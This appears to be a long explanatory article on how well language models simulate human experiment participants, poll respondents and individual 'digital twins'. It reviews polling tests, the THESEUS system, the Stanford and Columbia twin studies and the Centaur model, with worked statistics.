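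Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Average alignment scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, and the best score for effect sizes was 0.29. Scores on individual tests were often extreme, with a quarter above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1. Where people had shown an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. In a famous framing problem, people prefer a sure option when the wording stresses gains and a gamble when it stresses losses, but the models often chose the sure option in both cases.

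The researchers also compared four ways of setting up a participant: no description, an instruction to act as a human participant, added demographics, and a full life story. Telling the model to act as a participant improved results for 15 hypotheses and worsened them for 15. Adding demographics raised the average score by 0.034, and eight of the ten models improved. Adding a life story made no difference on average, but it could have a large effect in particular cases. With no description, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.50 on individual cognition and 0.51 on strategic games. With a life story, it scored 0.67 and 0.20. A researcher who chose the life story because it helped on reasoning problems would have made a trust game simulation much less accurate.

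The screening establishes that an effect exists, but the size a model has to match still comes from the original study. The original framing effect was 1.05 in standardised units, whereas a later meta-analysis estimated framing effects at 0.31. A simulation that produced an effect of 0.31 would look far too weak compared with the original.

### One experiment, three models

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, examined a single experiment more closely. In it, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and 244 of them also saw an AI-generated label on each headline, ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". The researchers turned each human rating into a prompt with that person's political affiliation, the headline and any label. They gave these prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and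 Llama 3.2 3B, and analyzed the answers in the same way as the human ratings.

Labels slightly raised the ratings given by people and by all three models. The researchers measured effect size with partial η², the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after excluding variation explained by the other factors.

| | Gap between own-side and other-side headlines (points) | Effect of labels (partial η²) | Difference in label effect by affiliation (partial η²) |
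|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.002 | negligible |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 0 | 0.168 | 0.011 |

GPT-5.2 came close to the human figures on the first two measures. Llama's label effect was 56 times the human one, and its simulated partisans did not favour their own side. The last column shows moderation, meaning how much an effect differs between groups, and no model matched people on it. A researcher using GPT-5.2 would have found almost no difference in how labels affect liberals and conservatives, while one using either of the other two models would have found a difference four or five times as large as the human one.

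## Replacing opinion polls

An error that shifts every simulated answer by the same amount shifts an opinion poll's average by that amount too, although it cancels out in an experiment that compares the averages of two groups.

Pollsters still have good reasons to want simulation to work. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports that only about 0.5–2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. High-quality polls have become scarcer as their cost has risen, while cheap opt-in polls, which anyone can join online, have multiplied. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) warns that bots and people answering only for the money are getting better at entering opt-in polls undetected. Gallup announced in 2026 that it had begun researching simulated respondents.

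### The first claim and the reply

Argyle and colleagues started the practice with a 2023 study of GPT-3. They wrote short descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and asked the model how each person had voted. GPT-3 matched the respondents' actual choices 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026).

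That is less impressive than it sounds, because the descriptions included the person's party. Suppose 90% of voters lean towards a party, 95% of those vote for its candidate, and the other 10% of voters split evenly. A rule that predicts people who lean towards a party will vote for its candidate, and guesses at random for everyone else, is right 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5% of the time. Leakage is less of a concern here than in most later studies, since the data ran up to the 2020 election and GPT-3's training data ended in 2019. But a model could predict most votes from party alone, without having seen the results.

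Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, studied attitudes that party affiliation determines less completely. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas copied from real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES and had it rate social and political groups on the survey's "feeling thermometer", from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They then checked the average and spread of the ratings, how the ratings related to the personas' characteristics, and how much the results depended on the prompt, the model and the date.

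The simulated ratings varied far less than the real ones, and small changes in the prompt's wording changed them. The same prompt also gave different results over a three-month period. This last problem may be the worst for pollsters, because many polls track change, such as a president's approval from one month to the next. A company running a simulated tracking poll could not tell a shift in public opinion from an update to the model.

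### Pew's test and partisan stereotypes

Pew Research Center published its own test on 30 September 2026. Smith and colleagues prompted models with profile information to create digital twins of survey respondents, and checked whether the twins' answers matched the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

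Smith and colleagues also report, in the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and portrayed some answers as nearly universal. Pew has a stake in the question because its work depends on interviewing people. Two days before the chapter was published, Deane (2026) stated in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew doesn't use AI to model public opinion.

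A model can produce near-unanimous answers even when its estimates of public opinion are accurate. Suppose 80% of Republicans favour a proposal, and the model estimates this correctly. If it gives the most probable answer for each Republican persona, 100% of its simulated Republicans will favour the proposal, which is 20 points too high. Rare answers disappear in the same way. If every persona has a 3% chance of saying "don't know", that is never the most probable answer, so nobody in the simulated poll gives it.

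How much a group's answers get exaggerated depends on which facts in the persona the model relies on. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models lean heavily on the person's party on every issue in their study, so the inferred opinions are largely stereotypes of what each party's supporters think. The models did much worse for people in uncommon combinations of groups, such as Black Republicans. This undercuts one of the most attractive arguments for simulation, that it could help with people who are hard to reach. A poll of 1,000 adults might include only a dozen Black Republicans, too few to estimate their opinions reliably. A simulated poll can include 1,000, but if the model is mostly guessing from the word "Republican", the extra responses add no information about Black Republicans.

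Kennedy and colleagues also found that random variation in how they built the prompt substantially changed the national result, even though the model received the same facts about the same people in the same wording. Reordering the facts in a persona is a change of this kind. Pollsters have no principled reason to put age before or after religion, so a result that depends on the order is partly arbitrary. A pollster who dislikes a result could also easily get a different one by changing the order.

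### Verasight's attempts

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has published the longest series of tests. It would benefit commercially if simulated surveys failed, but it has many fresh human answers to compare them with and has tried several ways to improve the simulation.

In the first test, in 2025, Verasight used plain persona prompts, describing each of 1,500 real respondents in a paragraph and asking several OpenAI models how that person would answer. On Donald Trump's job approval and the generic ballot (which party's candidate people would vote for in their congressional district), the models missed the real percentages by 4 to 23 points, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). GPT-4o-mini did best, missing Trump's approval by about 4 points, but it predicted approval for roughly 20% of the people who actually disapproved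 of him. It also almost never answered "don't know", though about 3% of real respondents did. Its error on Trump disapproval reached 15 points for Black respondents.

Verasight also asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes get built, a question pollsters rarely ask. GPT-4o-mini wrongly predicted which side had more support.

Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* switched to GPT-5, asked it to reason step by step, and gave it each person's turnout history and opinion of Trump's tariffs. The estimate for the generic ballot improved, but the one for Trump's approval got worse and the one for immigration stayed badly wrong. Morris and colleagues think this happens because the language model, unlike an ordinary statistical model of a survey, never learns from data how a person's traits relate to their answer to the question being asked. It has learned to predict language,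 and an extra fact can push its answer in either direction.

The results were worse outside politics. For Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, people in polling and market research submitted questions, which Verasight put to 2,000 adults and 2,000 simulated counterparts running on GPT-5.2. Over 52 questions on subjects such as health care, education and technology, the simulated percentages were off by 14.5 points on average. That average excludes questions that allowed several answers, which the researchers dropped from the main analysis because the model did so poorly on them. Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* found an average error of 19.8 points in a separate test. The model greatly overstated coffee drinking and favoured famous brands over regional ones. Giving it information about each person's related habits reduced some of these errors.

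In June 2026, Morris and colleagues described a much more elaborate system, THESEUS, which was meant to be the strongest simulated poll they could build. It doesn't need a survey sample to copy:

1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which records people's age, race, education, income and location but not their politics.
2. Add facts about the area each person lives in, such as its median income and its 2020 presidential vote.
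3. Use about 15,000 real interviews to estimate how demographics and location relate to party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits, then assign each agent values for these traits.
4. Give GPT-5.4 the complete profile and ask how likely the agent is to choose each answer. An agent might be 65% likely to approve of Trump, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely not to know.
5. Weight the agents so that together they match the population, as pollsters do with real samples.

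The fourth step counts a 5% chance of "don't know" as 5%, which avoids the problem of all simulated respondents giving the likeliest answer. THESEUS isn't especially cheap because of the 15,000 interviews in step 3, which Verasight estimates would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on its own panel. However, one set of interviews can be used for many simulated polls.

Across 16 political questions, the average error was 6.6 points. It varied widely between questions:

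| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Generic ballot | 1.8 |
| Trump approval | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Federal deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

To judge these errors, Morris and colleagues calculated a sampling floor. They repeatedly drew 1,000 people at random from their real interviews and measured how far each sample's results were from those of the full set. For an answer that half the public gives, chance alone produces an average error of about 1.3 points, so THESEUS came close to the floor on its two best questions. The floor somewhat understates the error of real polls, because it leaves out the error caused by people who never agree to an interview.

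More agents did not help. The error was 6.8 points with 500 agents and 6.7 with 5,000, which is about what the arithmetic predicts. The two sources of error combine roughly as

total error² ≈ (model error)² + (sampling error)²

On a question that splits the public evenly, the typical sampling error is 2.2 points with 500 agents and 0.7 with 5,000. If the model's own error is 6.6 points, increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduces the total error only from 7.0 to 6.6 points.

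Newer models, combinations of models and live news didn't help either, and some of them made the answers worse. Asking the model to reason through the agent's profile before answering did help, and cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. So did an optional step called anchoring, mainly on hard questions about recent events. For this the researchers asked the model directly what share of the public would give each answer, then moved the agents' average halfway towards that estimate. They did so by adding the same number δ to every agent's log-odds:

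ln[p′ ÷ (1 − p′)] = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] + δ

where *p* is the agent's original probability of giving an answer and *p′* the adjusted one. With δ = 0.44, an agent who was 50% likely to give an answer becomes 61% likely, while one who was 95% likely only moves to 97%, so the undecided move most. An anchored poll is partly a forecast, though. Its average depends as much on the model's direct estimate of national opinion as on the simulated people.

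### A right total from wrong groups

THESEUS had its largest subgroup errors for Democrats (13.8 points), Republicans (11.7) and independents (10.4), while its errors by race and age were mostly in the high single digits. Pollsters would not expect this, because a real poll usually includes plenty of Republicans and Democrats and is less reliable for small groups, such as Black voters. THESEUS simulated Republicans as less right-leaning, and Democrats as less left-leaning, than they are. It did not pull answers towards 50–50 in this way for other fairly uniform groups, including Black voters and college graduates.

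This is the opposite of the exaggeration that Pew found. I think the most likely reason is that, in the third step of the construction, separate statistical models predicted each agent's party, ideology and 2024 vote from demographics and location. If a group of people with the same demographics splits evenly between the parties, assigning party and past vote separately will make about half of the group's simulated Democrats Trump voters, whereas very few real Democrats voted for him. Given such a muddled profile, the language model reasonably gives a muddled answer. This would distort results for demographic groups much less, because the agents' demographics come from real people. Weighting could correct some of the problem, but the weights Verasight describes cover the combination of party and race, not party and past vote.

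An invented example shows how a national figure can be fairly accurate despite both kinds of error. Half of the public are Republicans and half are Democrats. In the second row, each simulated person gives the most common answer in their party. In the third row, the simulation assigns half of the party labels at random.

| | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
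| Real people | 80% | 40% | 40 | 60% |
| Likeliest answer only | 100% | 0% | 100 | 50% |
| Half the labels random | 70% | 50% | 20 | 60% |

The third simulation gets the national result exactly right, so a newspaper that printed that result would not find out that the estimates for both parties' voters were wrong by 10 points. A campaign that used the simulation to decide which party's voters to approach would do badly.

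Morris and colleagues also tried to separate the error caused by assigning political traits from the error caused by the language model. The assigned traits missed the real distributions by about 3.6 points, and the researchers attribute the remaining 3.0 points of the total error to the model. This split is only a rough guide, because errors from the two stages can cancel or reinforce each other. It does suggest that a better language model alone would leave much of the error in place.

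### Fourteen Senate races

All of these comparisons use other surveys as the human benchmark. An election is a better benchmark, and if the researcher freezes the forecast before the vote, the result cannot leak into it. Verasight did this for 14 competitive US Senate races in November 2026.

It drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of the population with 21 million cells, each of them a type of person in a particular place. The table had been adjusted to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. Verasight fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with the polling averages of the same day. It scored both on the two-party margin, the lead of one major party's candidate over the other's, using the root-mean-square error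 (RMSE):

RMSE = √[average of (forecast margin − real margin)²]

Squaring the errors makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The real margins come from preliminary returns of 5 November.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls were more accurate than the simulated voters, but neither method did well, and they differed by one race in calling winners. Much of the gap in RMSE comes from the difference in average lean. The squared RMSE equals the squared average lean plus the variance of the remaining error, so without the lean the error is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulated voters and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5.1, for the polls. Calibrating the personas to 2024, when Republicans won the presidency and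 the Senate, may have contributed to the lean if voters had since moved towards the Democrats. Real polls can detect such a shift by asking people, although these polls evidently missed some of it too.

The simulated voters were compared with an average of many polls, which is usually more accurate than a single poll and so a harder benchmark than most of the polls they might replace. But they also had advantages, such as a population built using real election results and a question whose answers depend heavily on party.

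Verasight also compared the simulated subgroups with the CNN Voter Poll and found a correlation of 0.79. The simulated voters usually got the direction of a demographic divide right but made it too small. They were least accurate for young voters, independents who lean towards neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. Party labels and voting history are least useful for predicting how these people will vote, and they are the people a campaign most wants to know about in a close race.

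### Firms that report success

Companies that sell simulated respondents report much better results. StatSocial builds its digital twins from the recorded behaviour of real individuals. Its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026) compares the twins' survey results in 19 topic categories with those from sources such as Pew, Gallup and the Census. The company advertises that its twins came within 0.7 points of each candidate's share of the 2024 popular vote.

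These benchmarks are published figures, and the training data of a language model in use in 2026 very probably includes who won in 2024 and by how much. Coming within 0.7 points of that result two years later is very weak evidence that the twins could have forecast it. The comparisons with published surveys have the same weakness when the survey results came out before the model's training cutoff.

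Electric Twin, another vendor, compared its simulated audience with human samples from several online platforms. A polling firm, Stack Data Strategy, collected the human answers, using the same quotas and weights for each platform and removing bots, duplicate accounts and people who failed attention checks. According to CMOtech UK, the simulated audience fell within the range of the human samples on most questions. The human samples differed from one another by as much as 20 points on voting intention.

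Falling within that range is an easy test to pass. If one platform puts a party at 20% and another at 40%, simulated estimates of 22% and 38% both pass. A single outlying platform could make the range that wide even if all the others agreed. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who treats a cheap online poll as the truth. A simulation may be no worse than the poll a client would otherwise have bought, particularly on subjects where bogus respondents distort the human figures. Dimock notes that bogus respondents especially affect estimates for young people and Hispanic adults. Comparing the accuracy of simulations and cheap polls requires a benchmark better than either, such as an election result or an expensive survey of randomly selected people, and the vendor's design had none for most of its questions.

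### Why familiar questions are the easy ones

The simulated polls that did well mostly asked about Trump or about voting for one of the two parties. Both subjects are easy to simulate. Pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval, so a model's training data includes the usual figures and how they differ between groups. Opinion on both subjects also follows people's politics closely. Morris and colleagues calculate that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and the generic ballot, so a persona that includes those three facts gives the model most of the information it needs to predict the answer.

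Neither applies to the question about Venezuela, on which THESEUS did worst. That question asked whether people had heard about an event that took place after GPT-5.4's training data ended, and the answer depends on how closely they follow the news. THESEUS also failed on the zoning and coffee questions, which didn't involve recent events, because party is a weak predictor of people's answers and there are few published polls to learn from.

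This severely limits the value of a simulated poll, because a client has little need for it on the questions it gets right. THESEUS's estimate of Trump's approval should be compared with last month's published average, which is free and usually within a few points of the current figure. Further training on survey answers might reduce the errors on unfamiliar questions, but Morris and colleagues point out that somebody would first have to run surveys about any new event.

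The library poll is one of the hard questions. No pollster has asked this town about Sunday opening, party is a weak predictor of who uses the library, and the council is considering a poll because it doesn't know the answer.

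## Simulating particular individuals

A poll only has to get the totals right. If the council wants to know which residents would lose most from Sunday closing, so that it can talk to them first, it needs correct answers about individuals. A digital twin is supposed to supply these, and researchers can check each of its answers against what the real person it simulates answered.

Teams at Stanford and Columbia built the two best-known sets of twins and reported that they were 85% and 88% as accurate, respectively, as people are at repeating their own answers. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they considerably overstate how good the twins are.

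### Two hours with an AI interviewer

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, took 1,052 US adults through four steps in the summer of 2024:

1. Interview. An AI interviewer worked through 99 scripted questions, beginning with a request for the person's life story. After each answer, GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on, and it asked about 80 follow-ups per interview. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each.
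2. Tests. The same people answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments.
3. Simulation. The researchers put each person's whole transcript into a prompt and had GPT-4o answer the same questions as that person.
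4. Retest. Two weeks later, participants repeated everything except the interview.

The script came from the American Voices Project, a sociological study by other researchers, so nobody had written the questions to suit the tests.

### What 85% means

The GPT-4o twins gave the same answer as the participant they simulated on 68.85% of the GSS questions. Participants matched their own earlier answers on 81.25%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which means the twins matched participants' answers 85% as often as participants matched their own, not that the twins got 85% of the answers right.

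Like the Twin-2K-500 ratio, this score should be compared with a baseline as well as a ceiling. In the same study, twins given only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the two-hour interview added 0.14.

In November 2026, Park and colleagues released a rewritten version under a new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They reran the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, dropped 27 GSS questions that nearly repeated interview questions, and moved the normalised scores to the supplement. The last column here shows the normalised scores.

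| Information about the person | Same answer as the person | Divided by retest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (everyone gets the most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving every participant the most popular answer to each question would score 75% on the measure that produced the famous 85%. The interview twins cover about half the distance from that baseline to human consistency, and the twins with both kinds of data cover about two-thirds. The demographic twins score almost no higher than the baseline. They still have some value when a researcher has a new question and doesn't yet know its most popular answer, because they reach that level without any survey results.

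The rerun also overturned one of the 2024 conclusions. In a test on 100 participants, Park and colleagues had found that interviews gave better predictions than survey answers, 0.85 to 0.76, but the model could not see any answers in the same category as the question being predicted. In the 2026 version, it could see a person's answers to neighbouring GSS questions, and interviews no longer had an advantage. Which method predicts better depends largely on how close the survey data is to the thing being predicted.

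Much shorter interviews work nearly as well. Randomly removing 80% of each transcript, which leaves the equivalent of 24 minutes, lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1% and kept about three-quarters of the gain over using demographics. Replacing the transcript with bullet points lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the facts in an interview seem to matter more than the way a person talks.

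Some of those facts are close to the survey answers. In their interviews, participants stated the answer to about one GSS question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. This is a legitimate use of the data, but predicting a life circumstance from a life story is easier than predicting a reaction to something new.

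### Games and experiments

Extra information did not improve predictions in the economic games. With each game's choices placed on a scale from 0 to 1, the 2026 twins were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, whatever information the model received. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and people who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

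In 2024 the participants showed a significant effect in four of the five experiments. The interview twins showed effects in the same four, but theirs were far too large. In an experiment on whether having power makes people less trusting, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations for the participants and 2.97 for the twins. In the 2026 version, twins with both interviews and survey answers overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for demographic twins. The correlation between real and simulated effects was 0.92, but with only five experiments that figure could easily change.

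Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a start-up that sells simulations of this kind, and a fourth holds equity in it. The data collection and first analyses took place before the company was founded, and the revisions afterward. Privacy rules prevent the interviews from being made public, so outsiders cannot build their own twins from them.

### Five hundred questions

Twin-2K-500 is valuable in large part because Toubia and colleagues made the data public. Their score of 88% is less impressive than Park and colleagues' 85%, because their accuracy measure is easier to score well on. Random guessing scores 59% on the Twin-2K-500 tasks but would get only about 27% of the GSS questions right.

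The tasks included 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement. People showed the expected result in 15 of them, at least in large part. The twins, running on GPT-4.1-mini, fully reproduced 8 of the 15. The failures follow a pattern, because in most of them the simulated answers were too sensible or too well informed:

- People estimating the number of African countries in the United Nations drift towards whatever number they have just seen. Among the twins, 98.8% gave the correct answer, 54, so the number had no influence.
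- Told that a vaccine carries a 5% risk of death and prevents a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, about 45% of people refused the vaccine. Only 4% of twins did.
- People judge a surgeon's decision more harshly when the patient dies. The twins approved of the decision either way.
- In a task where always betting on the likelier outcome is the best strategy, about 30% of people did so. Every twin did.

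The twins did reproduce other biases, including the framing effect, but they matched participants' political views less closely. About 45% of participants supported more deportations, while 74.1% of twins opposed them.

Toubia and colleagues tried about a dozen ways of building the twins, including summarizing the answers, using step-by-step reasoning, switching to a different model and fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed between 67.9% and 71.9%. In *Database Report*, the version published in *Marketing Science*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) suggested treating such results as a lower bound, since other researchers might find better methods. An obvious next step was to test the twins on unpublished questions.

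### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues took that step with a team of 23 researchers, each testing twins in an area they knew. Between April and June 2025, they invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 people took part. The 164 outcomes ranged from willingness to share a news story to views on hiring by algorithm. GPT-4.1 then completed each study in the role of each participant, with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt. The results appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

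The researchers compared these twins with cheaper alternatives:

| Information about the person | Accuracy (1 − MAD ÷ range) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to about 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

People in the same panel had scored 0.817 when they repeated earlier tasks. That is only a rough ceiling for the mega-study, because it used different questions and did not repeat them.

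Giving the model a person's 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over giving it demographics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain over a model that knew nothing about the person was 0.014. The correlation rose more clearly, from 0.145 to 0.197, and sometimes rose much more on a single outcome. For people's sense of lacking control, it rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

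The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, a problem discussed in its own section below. Different methods also produced similar answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from its human's, 0.175 from that of a model with no information, and 0.132 from that of a demographic twin. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes the twins as answering like an average woman instead of a particular one.

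Those distances are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they seem. Human answers are noisy, and in the earlier data people's answers were about 0.18 away from their own previous ones, so two decent predictors of the same person can easily be closer to each other than to that person. The nearly identical accuracy of the full and demographic twins is better evidence of stereotyping.

Park and colleagues answered the criticism in their 2026 version. They confirmed that demographic twins agree more often with a generic simulation (75%) than with the person (61%). But twins given both interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%).

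The teams disagree about how much detailed data helps, probably in large part because they used different tests. Park and colleagues' model predicted GSS answers from a life story and from other GSS answers. Peng and colleagues' model had to predict reactions to unfamiliar material from personality scales and reasoning tests. The teams also used different models, but a newer model is not necessarily better. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. They did not test Claude Opus 5.5.

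### Two kinds of correlation

The correlation of 0.86 for personality that Park and colleagues reported in 2026 is not directly comparable with the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues reported. Park and colleagues computed theirs across each person's traits, while Peng and colleagues computed theirs across people. A correlation across traits can be high even when every simulated twin is identical.

Suppose three residents rate three statements from 1 to 5, and the simulation gives all three the same twin.

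| | "Libraries are good for a town" | "Ours needs more money" | "I often go on Sundays" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Resident B | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Resident C | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Every twin | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The correlation between a resident's answers and their twin's across the three statements is 0.98 for A and B and 0.96 for C. For each statement, the correlation across the three residents is undefined because all three twins give the same answer. The simulation captures people's tendency to praise libraries more than they use them, but it contains no information about how A differs from B.

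In real personality data, too, a twin with average scores on every trait would put most people's traits in roughly the right order. Toubia and colleagues' participants, for example, averaged 4.00 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.71 for neuroticism. In Park and colleagues' 2026 results, demographic twins reached a correlation of 0.73 on personality, yet their average error of 0.65 points was no smaller than the error from giving everyone the sample average. Detailed data raised the correlation to 0.86, a real improvement, but demographic twins had already reached most of that.

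A council choosing which residents to contact needs the correlation across people.

### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

If answers follow a bell curve, the chance of correctly picking which of two people gave the higher answer is

chance = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

With *r* = 0.197 this is 56%, compared with 55% for demographic twins and 50% for a coin toss. That is close to useless for any one resident, but more useful for choosing groups. The tenth of residents whose twins object most to Sunday closing would, on average, object about 0.35 standard deviations more strongly than the town as a whole.

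Peng and colleagues also measured how many people's answers a conventional machine-learning method needs to match the twins. For each of the 106 outcomes with enough participants, they trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on some participants' answers to that question, then used it to predict everyone else's from the same background data the twins had. XGBoost needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation, or about 225 when both methods had only demographics.

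This is the twins' best result in the study, and they need no answers to the new question, whereas XGBoost must be trained on some. But the result measures how well the twins rank people, and they did worse on other measures. XGBoost needed only about 75 answers to match their accuracy. The twins' average answer to a question was 0.352 standard deviations from the human average, and Peng and colleagues point out that a survey of about 10 people would have a similar error. So the twins might replace a survey of 180 residents if the council wants to know whom to approach, but only a survey of about 10 if it wants to know what the town thinks.

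The council would first need detailed data on its residents. Toubia and colleagues paid each person $37. Park and colleagues paid $90 for the interview, tests and retest. They recommend collecting such data only for simulations that will serve many purposes. A section below covers how to combine weakly correlated twins with a small human sample.

The 500 answers also seem to contain limited predictive information. Even when XGBoost was trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Personality scales and reasoning tests are fairly weak predictors of whether someone will share a particular article, and a better language model cannot extract information the answers don't contain. Data more closely related to the question might predict better.

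### Who is simulated well, and on what

In the mega-study, twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Higher accuracy for moderates is to be expected, since both they and the twins avoid extreme answers.

Some of these gaps come from the people rather than the twins. Park and colleagues found that participants' own consistency also differed between groups, by 5.2 percentage points across political ideologies. Twins with both kinds of data had the same 5.2-point gap, down from 7.9 points for demographic twins. Detailed data also narrowed the gaps by education and income, but not every gap. Park and colleagues claimed in the 2024 version that interviews reduced racial bias in accuracy, but in the 2026 rerun the racial gap on the GSS was 1.8 points wider for interview twins than for demographic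 twins. The gap by religious attendance also grew when the model had both kinds of data.

How well a model simulates a person depends at least as much on the topic as on the person. Peng and colleagues found higher correlations for reasoning tasks, for how people deal with technology, and for social topics such as conflict and personality. Correlations were lower for politics and for questions where one answer makes a person look good, because the twins tended to give that answer. They were also lower when different participants saw different versions of a question, as happens in many experiments.

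The errors were also systematic. Compared with the people they simulated, the twins had more faith that people are fair, were more willing to pay taxes for universal health care, and were more accepting of algorithmic hiring. They saw online ad targeting as less intrusive and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. A company testing an algorithmic hiring tool on these twins would have overestimated how accepting people are of it.

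Experts could not anticipate such errors. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both humans and twins. The real human effect fell within the 95% confidence interval of their predictions in all five experiments, but the twins' effect fell outside it in three. Even someone who knows a field well may therefore be unable to tell which of a twin's answers to distrust.

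### Training instead of prompting

All the twins in the tables above rely on a prompt. Park and colleagues compared their prompted twins with a model they fine-tuned from the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B, measuring eight distortions, such as answers that vary too little and effects that are too large. The fine-tuned model closed a median of 69% of the gap between demographic prompting and human behaviour, compared with 53.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 prompted with interviews and surveys. Fine-tuning on demographics alone closed only 28%, so the fine-tuned model needed the detailed data to do this well.

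The gains did not extend to the economic games, where the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Its average error there, 0.24, was still smaller than that of any prompted twin, which again shows that a low average error is weak evidence that a model captures differences between individuals. Fine-tuning has not always helped in other studies. Toubia and colleagues' fine-tuned twins, trained on 500 examples, scored 69.6%, about two points below the same model with a plain prompt.

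## Training a model on records of human choices: Centaur

Park and colleagues fine-tuned their model on interviews and survey answers. Centaur learned instead from psychology experiments, many of which ask people to make the same kind of small decision repeatedly, such as which of two slot machines to play next. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) presents Centaur as a model that can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

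There is strong evidence that Centaur can predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones, mixed evidence that it behaves like a person when it goes through an experiment by itself, and little evidence that it explains how people think. Discussions often treat these claims as one.

### Building Centaur

Binz and colleagues first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments cover gambling, memory, learning by trial and error, planning and other tasks. The researchers turned each person's session into one long text containing the instructions, what the person saw and every response. An invented session might begin like this:

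> There are two slot machines, F and J. You press J and get 44 points. You press J and get 31 points. You press F and get 58 points. You press

The model has to say how likely the person is to press each key next. During training it pays a penalty for each human choice:

penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the choice the person made)

If the person presses F and the model gave F a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 0.22. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. The rest of the text is not penalized, so training rewards the model only for predicting what people do.

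The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues left those parameters alone and added small adapters that correct the output of each layer:

output = XW + αXL₁L₂

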